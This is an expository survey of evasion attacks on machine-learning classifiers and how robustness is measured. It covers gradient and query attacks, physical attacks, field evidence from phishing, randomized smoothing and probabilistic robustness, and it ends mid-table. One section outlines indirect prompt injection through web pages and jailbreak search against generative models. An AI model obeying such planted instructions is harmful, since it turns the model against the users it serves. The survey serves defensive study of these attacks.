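The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε and would have stopped at (0.60, 0.40). PGD recomputes the gradient there, which shows that the second pixel has moved too far. PGD can still get stuck where no small step helps, so a failed search does not prove that no error exists within the budget.

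Program files and text cannot change by tiny amounts, so attackers have to replace whole bytes or tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a method that uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then tests which works best. Trying more candidates helped only up to a point, because the method had already used the gradient to find the important positions.

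### Searching with queries or a substitute model

An attacker who sees the model's scores, but not its internals, can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly in each direction:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)] ÷ 2h.

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to the i-th pixel value alone. Estimating a single gradient for a picture with 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries, so practical methods reduce the number, for example by changing many pixels at once in random directions. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in all.

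If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture the model already gets wrong and move it towards the clean one, rejecting any move that makes the label correct again. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two pictures is an efficient way to begin, because ten queries locate a boundary between right and wrong answers to within 1/1,024 of the distance between them.

Even random guessing becomes a search if the attacker can see the results and try again. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of random changes to a picture. An attacker who tries 300 independent changes will find an error with probability

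1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across pictures of handwritten digits and submitted them to a model that had the strongest known defence against small changes. Finding an error took a median of six queries. If every line were equally likely to cause an error, the chance per query would be about 11%.

Attackers can also manage with almost no queries to the target. They train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and try the resulting pictures on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is, how complex the substitute is and how well the attacker can guess the target's training data. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which at most 33% of such attacks succeeded when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% of white-box attacks.

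### Generative models and hostile text

For generative models, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which someone tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. It also adds a capability, resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

These additions separate two kinds of hostile text. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user and types the text. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text where the model will find it, and the user may be the victim. For example, a user asks a model to summarise a web page where a stranger has written a line that looks like an instruction. The stranger needs no account with the service and may never see the output. A good summary would be much the same without the line, so the line is an input perturbation, and the model errs if it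 obeys.

Direct attacks fit the definition less well. If a user rewrites a forbidden request in an unusual form, its meaning stays the same and the model should still refuse. NIST attributes some failures to refuse to safety training that covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so the model can interpret the rewritten request but may not classify it as forbidden. In effect, the attacker chooses a distribution shift. But an attacker can also write a request from scratch, with no original input to compare it with.

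Attackers use the same search methods as they do against classifiers. They can follow gradients on a model with public parameters and reuse the resulting attack on a closed model, or they can have a second model write and revise the attacks, which requires only query access to the target.

### Five kinds of permitted change

A perturbation budget is only one way to limit what an attacker may do. Gilmer and colleagues classify the limits by whether the attacker can choose the starting input and by what must remain true of the final input.

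| Permitted change | Starting point | What must remain true | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given | Nobody can tell the input from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving | Given | The content is the same | A pirated sports stream |
| Non-suspicious | Attacker's choice | The input looks genuine to a person | Banned visitors who pass both face-recognition cameras and guards |
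| Content-constrained | Attacker's choice | The input carries a certain kind of content or still works | Malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained | Attacker's choice | Nothing | A thief who unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade a program that compares streams with the original broadcast. The streamer has to show that particular match, and viewers must be able to follow it, but they will put up with an odd crop or a thick border. The viewers also want the stream to evade detection, so the changes can be obvious to them.

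The guards do not know the banned visitors' faces but watch for odd behaviour. A visitor can use any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face, however different from their own, because the guards have nothing to compare it with. If nobody watches the cameras, the case becomes unconstrained.

Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that preserves what it does, but this doesn't let them change each number in a model's input independently. Suppose a detector of network attacks receives three numbers for each connection: 12,000 bytes, 10 packets and an average of 1,200 bytes per packet. A gradient step might lower the average to 900 without changing the other two, but no real connection could have those three values. NIST cites two studies that found this problem when researchers applied attacks designed for images to network traffic and similar data.

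An attacker may benefit from an indistinguishable change, which makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but can usually use a more visible one instead. Other researchers have proposed altering medical scans as a realistic use of indistinguishable changes. Raff and colleagues reply that anyone with enough access to alter a scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

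The word "perturbation" can be misleading when the attacker chooses the starting point. A spammer who writes an advertisement from scratch has not altered an earlier message, and a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with a picture is not modifying a correct original. Both are evasion attacks, but there is no original input from which to measure a perturbation budget.

### The dispute over small perturbations

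Gilmer and colleagues used the stop sign with a bag over it, among other examples, to question the small perturbation budgets in most defence papers. In another example, a driver alters a licence plate slightly so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person may review the photograph, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well. In a third, someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. Ordinary forgery may work better, because a bank clerk who sees that the picture of the cheque doesn't match the payment will reverse the payment.

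They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary picture wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered pictures. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 12%, an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20.

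They also tested whether the same defended digit model's protection against small changes would carry over to large ones, altering only the background of each picture, but by any amount. The digits remained readable, but the model's robustness fell to 0%. The defence was not designed to withstand such changes, so the result shows only that a person who cares about content, like the boxing pirate, would not have to stay within the limit it was built for.

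Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and use them repeatedly. The fast gradient sign method selects one point near each picture. These points are a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet most undefended models fail on them. A defence that removes those errors may be worthwhile even if it adds some ordinary errors, depending on how often attackers appear. In one comparison Goodfellow cites, the defended model was preferable to the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers of the assumed kind.

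Goodfellow also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that understanding why harmless-looking changes alter a model's answer is scientifically important, even if no criminal ever uses them. These replies give good reasons to study small perturbations, but they do not identify an attacker who is limited to them. Two years after the original criticism, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still said it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision models in use.

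### Who moves first

An attack procedure that does not use the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn. If the procedure depends on the model f, it produces inputs from a distribution q(f) that changes with f. The defender can train on samples from q(f) to get a new model g, but the attacker then draws from q(g), which the defender has not seen.

The order of moves can matter even when each side has only two options. In this invented example, the numbers are the model's error rates:

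| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 5% |

The error rate is 5% if the attacker commits to an attack first, because the defender can then pick the model that best resists it. The rate rises to 60% if the defender commits to a model first and the attacker can find out which one. If the defender secretly picks a model at random, the average error rate is 32.5% until the attacker infers the choice from the model's outputs.

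Gilmer and colleagues point out that defence papers generally assume the defender moves first, but that some proposed detectors of adversarial examples make sense only if the attacker moves first. Such a detector learns to recognise the output of known attacks, and attackers who know about it can change their method. In practice, attackers and defenders often respond to each other over many rounds. Spammers once misspelled words that filters associated with spam, and researchers built a filter to cope with the misspellings. It could not stop every future trick, but it was useful because many spammers were misspelling words.

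Some attacks require a model to create but stay fixed afterwards. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most pictures. Once an attacker has calculated a pattern and printed it on a thousand stickers, the defender can collect a few and train on them. The attacker then has to calculate and print a new pattern. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining for a related reason, since it can make an attack out of date before the attacker benefits from it. How well retraining works depends on how much the new model differs from the old one, because universal perturbations often work on several models.

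### Attacks through objects and sensors

A picture file reaches a model exactly as the attacker made it, but a marked road sign does not. The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in different light, and adds noise of its own. To allow for this, an attacker can look for a change that works on average over such conditions:

maximise E over t from T of L(t(x + δ), y),

where t is a random transformation, such as a different angle or dimmer light, and T is the range of conditions that the attacker expects. This approach is called expectation over transformation. It reverses the usual role of natural perturbations: fog and glare, which cause errors for the engineer, are here an obstacle for the attacker.

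Physical attacks that work in a laboratory may fail elsewhere. Raff and colleagues examine two such attacks. One is a printed patch, worn on a hat, that prevents face recognition. It worked much less well on models other than the one its designers had used, and a guard would notice it. The other is a sound that makes a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker, but it seemed to require a room of known size and a fixed distance between loudspeaker and microphone.

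An attacker can also interfere with the sensor instead of the scene, such as by dazzling a camera or sending false signals to a distance sensor. This may require detailed knowledge of the sensor but none of the model. The recorded data can look like a sensor fault or glare from a low sun, so the list of natural faults is a useful start for testing. But the probabilities on that list no longer apply, because the attacker chooses when the disturbance happens and can aim it at several sensors at once. Extra sensors still make an attack more difficult. Apple's face unlock checks a face's depth and heat as well as its picture, according to Gilmer and colleagues, so a printed photograph is not enough to fool it.

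### What real attackers do

The most direct evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, websites that imitate a bank or other business to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, by the paper's count (NIST's summary gives 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of 100 that appeared to use evasion, the attackers had relied on old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The imitated business's logo was missing from 13 of these pages and differed from the usual one on 12.

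This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. As *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out, researchers inferred the attackers' strategies from the pages, and only the attackers could confirm them. The sample also consisted of pages the model was uncertain about, so it would miss a sophisticated attack that made the model confidently label a phishing page as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

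*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the finding about simple tricks. The researchers tested seven detectors on real phishing pages, using up to 451,000 pages for most detectors, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers removed logos or changed their colours, imitated harmless ones, or left out elements a detector relied on, such as the login form. One page displayed "FACEBOOK" in capitals in a different typeface.

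When Ji and colleagues added newer versions of companies' logos to one detector's reference list, it caught 88% of the pages that imitated companies it knew, up from 74%. Many of the earlier misses therefore came from an outdated list, which is closer to distribution shift than to evasion. Ji and colleagues also found that calculated perturbations could defeat several detectors in the laboratory, so attackers may avoid such perturbations because easier methods work.

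The resources an attack requires could explain that choice. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. Research papers usually count an attack's queries, but a criminal may care more about hours of work. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, of which only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

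Real attackers also have to get past defenses other than the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and the response is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

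Simple methods can still cause heavy losses. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. The attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Raff and colleagues report that fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million.

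Evidence from other fields is thinner. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that an attacker without gradients might run much the same search but pick replacements at random. If so, a gradient-based test would still be informative because it would find similar weaknesses with less effort.

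Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need a model specially hardened against attacks, and they support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the hardened model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

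z = p · A.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The answer changes a great deal if successful attacks are more expensive than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge they can be. If each costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

z = k · p · A ÷ (1 − p + k · p).

For k = 20, this is 16 percentage points. A bank and a photo-sorting app could therefore reasonably make opposite choices even if they face the same share of attacks.

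The calculation also treats p as fixed, although attackers adapt to what works. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their other security. The phishing pages in both studies date from 2021 to 2023, so they aren't evidence of what attackers do now that AI agents can write and run much of the necessary code.

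## Why a random change and a chosen change differ so much

An attacker who can compute gradients can often cause an error with a change far smaller than the random noise a model usually tolerates. For a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, one can calculate this difference in size exactly, and it depends mainly on how many numbers the input contains.

### The half-space formula

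A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the products, and picks a label by whether the total exceeds a threshold. The pictures whose total equals the threshold form a flat surface, the decision boundary. Suppose the model labels a clean picture x₀ correctly, and the correct label stays the same however the picture is altered. The error set is then the half-space on the far side of the boundary. The shortest path from x₀ to an error meets the boundary at a right angle. Let D be the length of this path, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

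Now add Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, because the rest moves the picture parallel to it. That part also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The model errs when it exceeds D, so the error rate is

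μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for D gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues give an example with noise of σ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for an input of n numbers. For a picture with 3,072 values, this is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With three values, the typical length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

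The attacker can make such small changes because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose all the weights have the same size. If the attacker moves each of the 3,072 values one unit in the harmful direction, the total moves by 3,072 units. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about √3,072, or 55 units. The attacker can therefore cover the distance of 0.23 by changing each value by 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The noise typically changes each value by about 25 steps but causes an error only once in a hundred tries.

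Making errors under noise rarer moves the nearest error away only slowly. These are the distances for σ = 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise, σ = 0.6, the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away. A person can hardly see a change of that size in an ImageNet picture. No tester could confirm such an error rate by sampling, because it would take more than 10¹⁵ noisy pictures.

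### The square root of the dimension

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to chosen changes by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves a picture only about 1/√d closer to or further from the boundary where the label changes, so reaching the boundary in such a direction takes a path about √d times as long as the shortest one. The value of √d is about 55 for a picture with 3,072 values and about 400 for the larger pictures in ImageNet.

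Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to curved boundaries and to a case between noise and a full attack. In this case, chance picks m directions, and the attacker looks for the smallest harmful change that combines them. On average, m random directions out of d capture a share m/d of the squared length of the most harmful direction. The attacker therefore has to go about

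√(d/m)

times as far as an attacker with no such restriction. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and a nearest error at 0.23, this gives:

| Directions available (m) | Share of all directions | Factor | Typical distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | All | 1 | 0.23 |
| 768 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 192 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 31 | About 1/100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1/3,072 | 55 | About 13, with wide variation |

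An attacker limited to 1% of the directions can cause an error with a change less than half as long as typical noise. An attacker who can only send queries can measure how the model's score changes along 31 random directions with 62 queries, compared with 6,144 for the whole gradient. On a linear model, this smaller search finds an error about ten times as far away as the nearest one. An attacker with partial knowledge of the model is therefore more effective than random noise but less effective than a white-box attacker.

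Fawzi and colleagues also tried partly random directions. They limited the attack to combinations of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random, with one direction for every 228 input values. For that ratio, the formula gives a factor of about 15. The resulting message changed the model's label to "pineapple", but the altered picture looked the same as the original.

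For curved boundaries, the rule holds if the boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. If m is at least a few hundred and equals 1% of the total number of directions, their proof requires the ball's radius to be at least about 500 times the shortest distance from the picture to the boundary. The actual distance to the boundary within those m directions is then, with high probability, between about 0.9 and 1.5 times the distance the formula gives.

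### How closely real networks follow the formulas

Neural networks aren't linear, so Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the networks' boundaries are flat enough near real pictures for the √(d/m) rule to hold. They measured distances in random subspaces for four image networks, using 1,000 test pictures per network and between 1/100 and 1/4 of the directions. On average, the distances were 0% to 10% greater than the rule predicts. Individual pictures varied more, especially when m was small.

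Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula. For each test picture, they looked for the noise level at which a network errs 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures in their two collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. Because the search can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. The network that departed most from the formula had been adversarially trained, and its errors were further away than predicted.

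In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network classify a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of tries. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search could end at any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. A prediction based on how often one wrong label appears does not limit how close the other wrong labels are.

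A network for handwritten digits was an exception to this pattern. It withstood small chosen changes unusually well but handled noise worse than an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves

There is also a theorem that assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. Let E be any error set and μ, below one half, the probability that Gaussian noise around x₀ lands in it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that for a noisy picture x and any distance ε,

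P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

with equality when E is a half-space. It follows that the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy pictures have an error within 0.23, and at least 99% have one within 0.47. Retraining cannot change this unless it lowers the error rate under noise. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were already close to the limit.

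The theorem limits how far a typical noisy picture is from an error, but not how far the clean picture is from one. Suppose a model with 3,072 inputs is wrong on exactly those pictures that are more than 5.71 away from the clean picture x₀. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost always has a length near 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy picture is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture has no error within 5.71. Conversely, if the only errors lie in a tiny ball beside the clean picture, noise will almost never land there, but an attacker may find it.

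A noise test therefore cannot prove how far the nearest error is from a clean picture. The half-space formula often gives a good estimate because many networks have nearly flat boundaries, but an engineer who relies on it has to check that the model being tested does too. The theorem also applies only to Gaussian noise and straight-line distance, so an error rate measured in fog cannot replace μ.

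### Why harmful directions exist

Geometry explains how far away the errors are, but not why a network's boundary lies so close to ordinary pictures. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) illustrate one possible reason with square pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The pictures with vertical lines are slightly brighter throughout, and the others are slightly darker. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, but it can classify every picture correctly by adding up the brightness. If the brightness differs from neutral by 0.02 per pixel in a 25-pixel picture, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing every pixel by 0.02, a total distance of √25 × 0.02 = 0.1. A more flexible classifier that responds to the line's direction errs only if the attacker visibly alters the line.

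Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that networks rely on many such patterns, which they called non-robust features because a small change can reverse them, even though they do predict the label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment behind this theory in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered each training picture slightly so that a network gave it a particular wrong label, then stored it under that label. The pictures look mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on them classified ordinary test pictures much better than chance, so the small changes must have contained patterns that help to predict the labels. Following the gradient tends to produce such a pattern, while random noise is very unlikely to.

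Crawford and colleagues argue that some attacks instead exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network, which they call an adversarial bug. To distinguish bugs from non-robust features, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and check whether an altered picture also changes the copies' answers. If the copies hardly react, the attack probably exploits a bug. With very small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly used non-robust features.

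Bugs can also be fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to altered pictures. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but pictures designed not to affect other copies of the network returned to their original label 86% of the time. A bug of this kind would probably fail on a printed road sign, which a camera captures from changing angles. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds of attack lie on a spectrum. Their test also assumes that copies of a network learn similar boundaries.

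### Turning noise into a guarantee

Although a noise test says little for certain about the model under test, engineers can use it to build a different model that comes with a guarantee. The method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, asks f for a label each time, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the label A to every picture within the distance

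R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f errs on 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1, then R = 0.23, the same distance as in the half-space formula.

The proof for two labels shows why the distances match. Suppose an attacker shifts the picture by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The only known fact about f is that it answers A on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that satisfy this condition, the one that answers A least often on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even this worst classifier still answers A with probability

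Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well, so A still wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f.

In a test on a sample of ImageNet, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the unaltered pictures correctly. For 49% of the pictures, the label was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change within a radius of 0.5. A change of that length could alter a thousand pixel values by 4 brightness steps each. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because it also hides details that f uses.

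The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may misclassify an image almost identical to the picture, so a developer who certifies g but installs f alone to save time loses the protection. Even for g, computers have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to certify a radius, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and left a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius they can certify at that confidence is about 3.8σ.

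The program returns no label when the sampled votes for the top two labels are nearly equal, so an attacker may also be able to disrupt the service by pushing a picture towards a tie, without causing a wrong label. The guarantee covers only changes that are small in straight-line distance. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the radius, as does adding a conspicuous sticker.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

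Average accuracy under noise can hide a concentration of errors on a few inputs. Suppose two models are each right on 99% of noisy pictures. The first errs on 1% of the changes to every picture, while the second errs on every change to 1% of the pictures and never on the others. Probabilistic robustness separates them because it applies to one picture at a time:

P[f(x + δ) = y], for δ drawn from r,

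where r is a stated distribution of perturbations and y is the correct label. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance ρ and count a picture as a success if the model is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of its perturbations. With ρ = 0.5%, the first model succeeds on no pictures and the second on 99% of them.

When some errors are worse than others, the model's loss carries more information than a count of errors. Write ℓ(δ) for the loss on a picture after the change δ. Robey and colleagues discuss several ways to summarise it:

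- The average is E[ℓ(δ)].
- The q-norm, which Rice and colleagues proposed in 2021, is (E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q). It equals the average for q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q grows.
- The ρ-quantile is the smallest number u for which P[ℓ(δ) > u] ≤ ρ. It ignores how large the losses above u are.
- The tail average is the mean loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. It equals the minimum over α of α + E[max(ℓ(δ) − α, 0)] ÷ ρ.
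- The worst case is the maximum of ℓ(δ) over all permitted changes.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely perturbations, of which 90 give a loss of 0.1, eight a loss of 1 and two a loss of 6. The average is 0.29, the q-norm for q = 2 is 0.90, and the worst case is 6. With ρ = 5%, the quantile is 1 and the tail average is (2 × 6 + 3 × 1) ÷ 5 = 3. If the two largest losses rose from 6 to 60, the quantile would stay at 1 but the tail average would rise to 24.6. In finance, the quantile and tail average are called value at risk and conditional value at risk. Robey and colleagues train with the tail average because it is never below the quantile and is easier to minimise. They find the q-norm hard to compute during training and its parameter hard to interpret, since q = 10 does not correspond to a particular share of perturbations.

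Even a very small tolerance makes the requirement much weaker than full adversarial robustness. If random changes are spread evenly through a ball of radius ε around a picture with 3,072 values, a flat boundary cuts off no more than 1% of the ball as long as it is at least about 2.33 ÷ √3,072 = 0.042 times ε from the centre. It must be at least ε away, about 24 times as far, to keep the whole ball free of errors. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers on two overlapping groups of normally distributed data. The accuracy a classifier must give up to meet the requirement shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows for any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

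One of their CIFAR-10 models withstood at least 99% of random changes on an estimated 88.6% of test pictures, when each value could change by up to 8 brightness steps. The estimate came from testing 100 random changes per picture. Under a gradient attack with the same limit, the model classified only 0.7% of pictures correctly.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Probabilistic robustness requires a distribution r, which engineers often don't have. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose taking the lowest value over a set of plausible distributions:

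minimum over r in the set 𝒫 of P[f(x + δ) = y], for δ drawn from r.

Suppose a car has one of two cameras, and the model is right on 99% of pictures with noise from the first and 93% of pictures with noise from the second. If nobody knows which camera the car has, the measure gives 93%, the lower of the two accuracies.

This value can't exceed the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set 𝒫. It also can't fall below adversarial robustness if every distribution in 𝒫 stays within the same perturbation budget. If 𝒫 contains every distribution within that budget, the value equals adversarial robustness, as in distributionally robust optimisation. The choice of 𝒫 therefore determines whether the measure describes uncertain noise or an attacker.

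Wang and colleagues estimate the minimum by training a small network to generate the most harmful noise from a mixture of several normal distributions. They tested one CIFAR-10 network, allowing each value to change by up to 16 brightness steps, and counted only pictures it had labelled correctly before the change. The CIFAR-10 network was right under 97.2% of evenly distributed random changes and 76.3% of changes from the learned distribution. After a short gradient attack, it was right on 3.1% of pictures, and after a stronger set of attacks, it was right on none.

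Although they describe the measure as conservative, the estimate can be too high because the search may miss the worst distribution in the set, and their results suggest that it does. In theory, noise that can adapt to each picture should do at least as much harm as noise that cannot, but in one comparison the network was right under 84.2% of the changes that could depend on the picture and only 73.3% of those that could not. A safety engineer should therefore treat the estimate as an upper limit on the true minimum accuracy.

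### Which measure fits which threat model

The choice of measure depends on where the change comes from, what a rare error costs, and whether anyone can search for errors.

| Measure | Threat model it fits |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy under corruption | A known natural source, where the overall number of errors matters |
| Probabilistic robustness with tolerance ρ | A known natural source, where nearly every input must be reliable |
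| Tail average of the loss | A known natural source, where rare errors can be very costly |
| Lowest probabilistic robustness over a set | A natural source with an unknown distribution, if the set contains it |
| Adversarial robustness | An attacker who can search for the worst change within a budget |
| Certified radius of a smoothed classifier | The same attacker, where the engineer needs a proof for straight-line distance |

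The measures based on a distribution also suit an attacker who doesn't search for the worst change to each input. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes a "lazy adversary" who instead picks a set of changes and a probability for each. A vandal who puts random stickers on signs without checking the results is roughly in this position.

If an attacker can keep trying random changes and see which ones work, the model needs a much lower error rate. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below 1%, the model must err on no more than about one random change in 100,000. Even that isn't enough against an attacker who learns from each answer, because later attempts are no longer random.

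## Whether training against one kind protects against another

In experiments with image classifiers, training on noisy pictures has given almost no protection against strong attacks. Training on attacks makes many models more resistant to noise, but it lowers their accuracy on clean pictures and can make them much less accurate on foggy ones.

### The two training procedures

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers, written θ, to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Noise training adds a random change δ to each picture first:

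minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [E over δ from r of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Here r is the distribution of the noise and L is the loss. The program does not calculate the inner average exactly. For each small batch of pictures, it takes three steps:

1. It draws one random change for each picture and adds it.
2. It computes the loss on the noisy pictures, using their original labels.
3. It adjusts θ slightly to lower that loss.

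The changes to each picture are new on every pass through the training set, so the model trains on many noisy versions of it.

Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Adversarial training differs from training on random perturbations only in the first step, where the program runs an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) on the current model instead of drawing a random change. It has to run a new attack on every batch because each update to the model's parameters θ changes which perturbations are most harmful. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations per batch, so training takes roughly ten times as long.

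The two formulas can favour different models. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the permitted changes to a picture and 5 on the other 1%, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on all of them. Noise training favours A because its average loss is lower (0.149 against 0.5), while adversarial training favours B because its maximum loss is lower (0.5 against 5).

### What PRBench measured

The broadest comparison comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, who evaluated 229 models on seven collections of pictures, using ten network designs. These are some of their results for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10:

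| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Survival under noise of radius 0.03 | Survival under noise of radius 0.12 |
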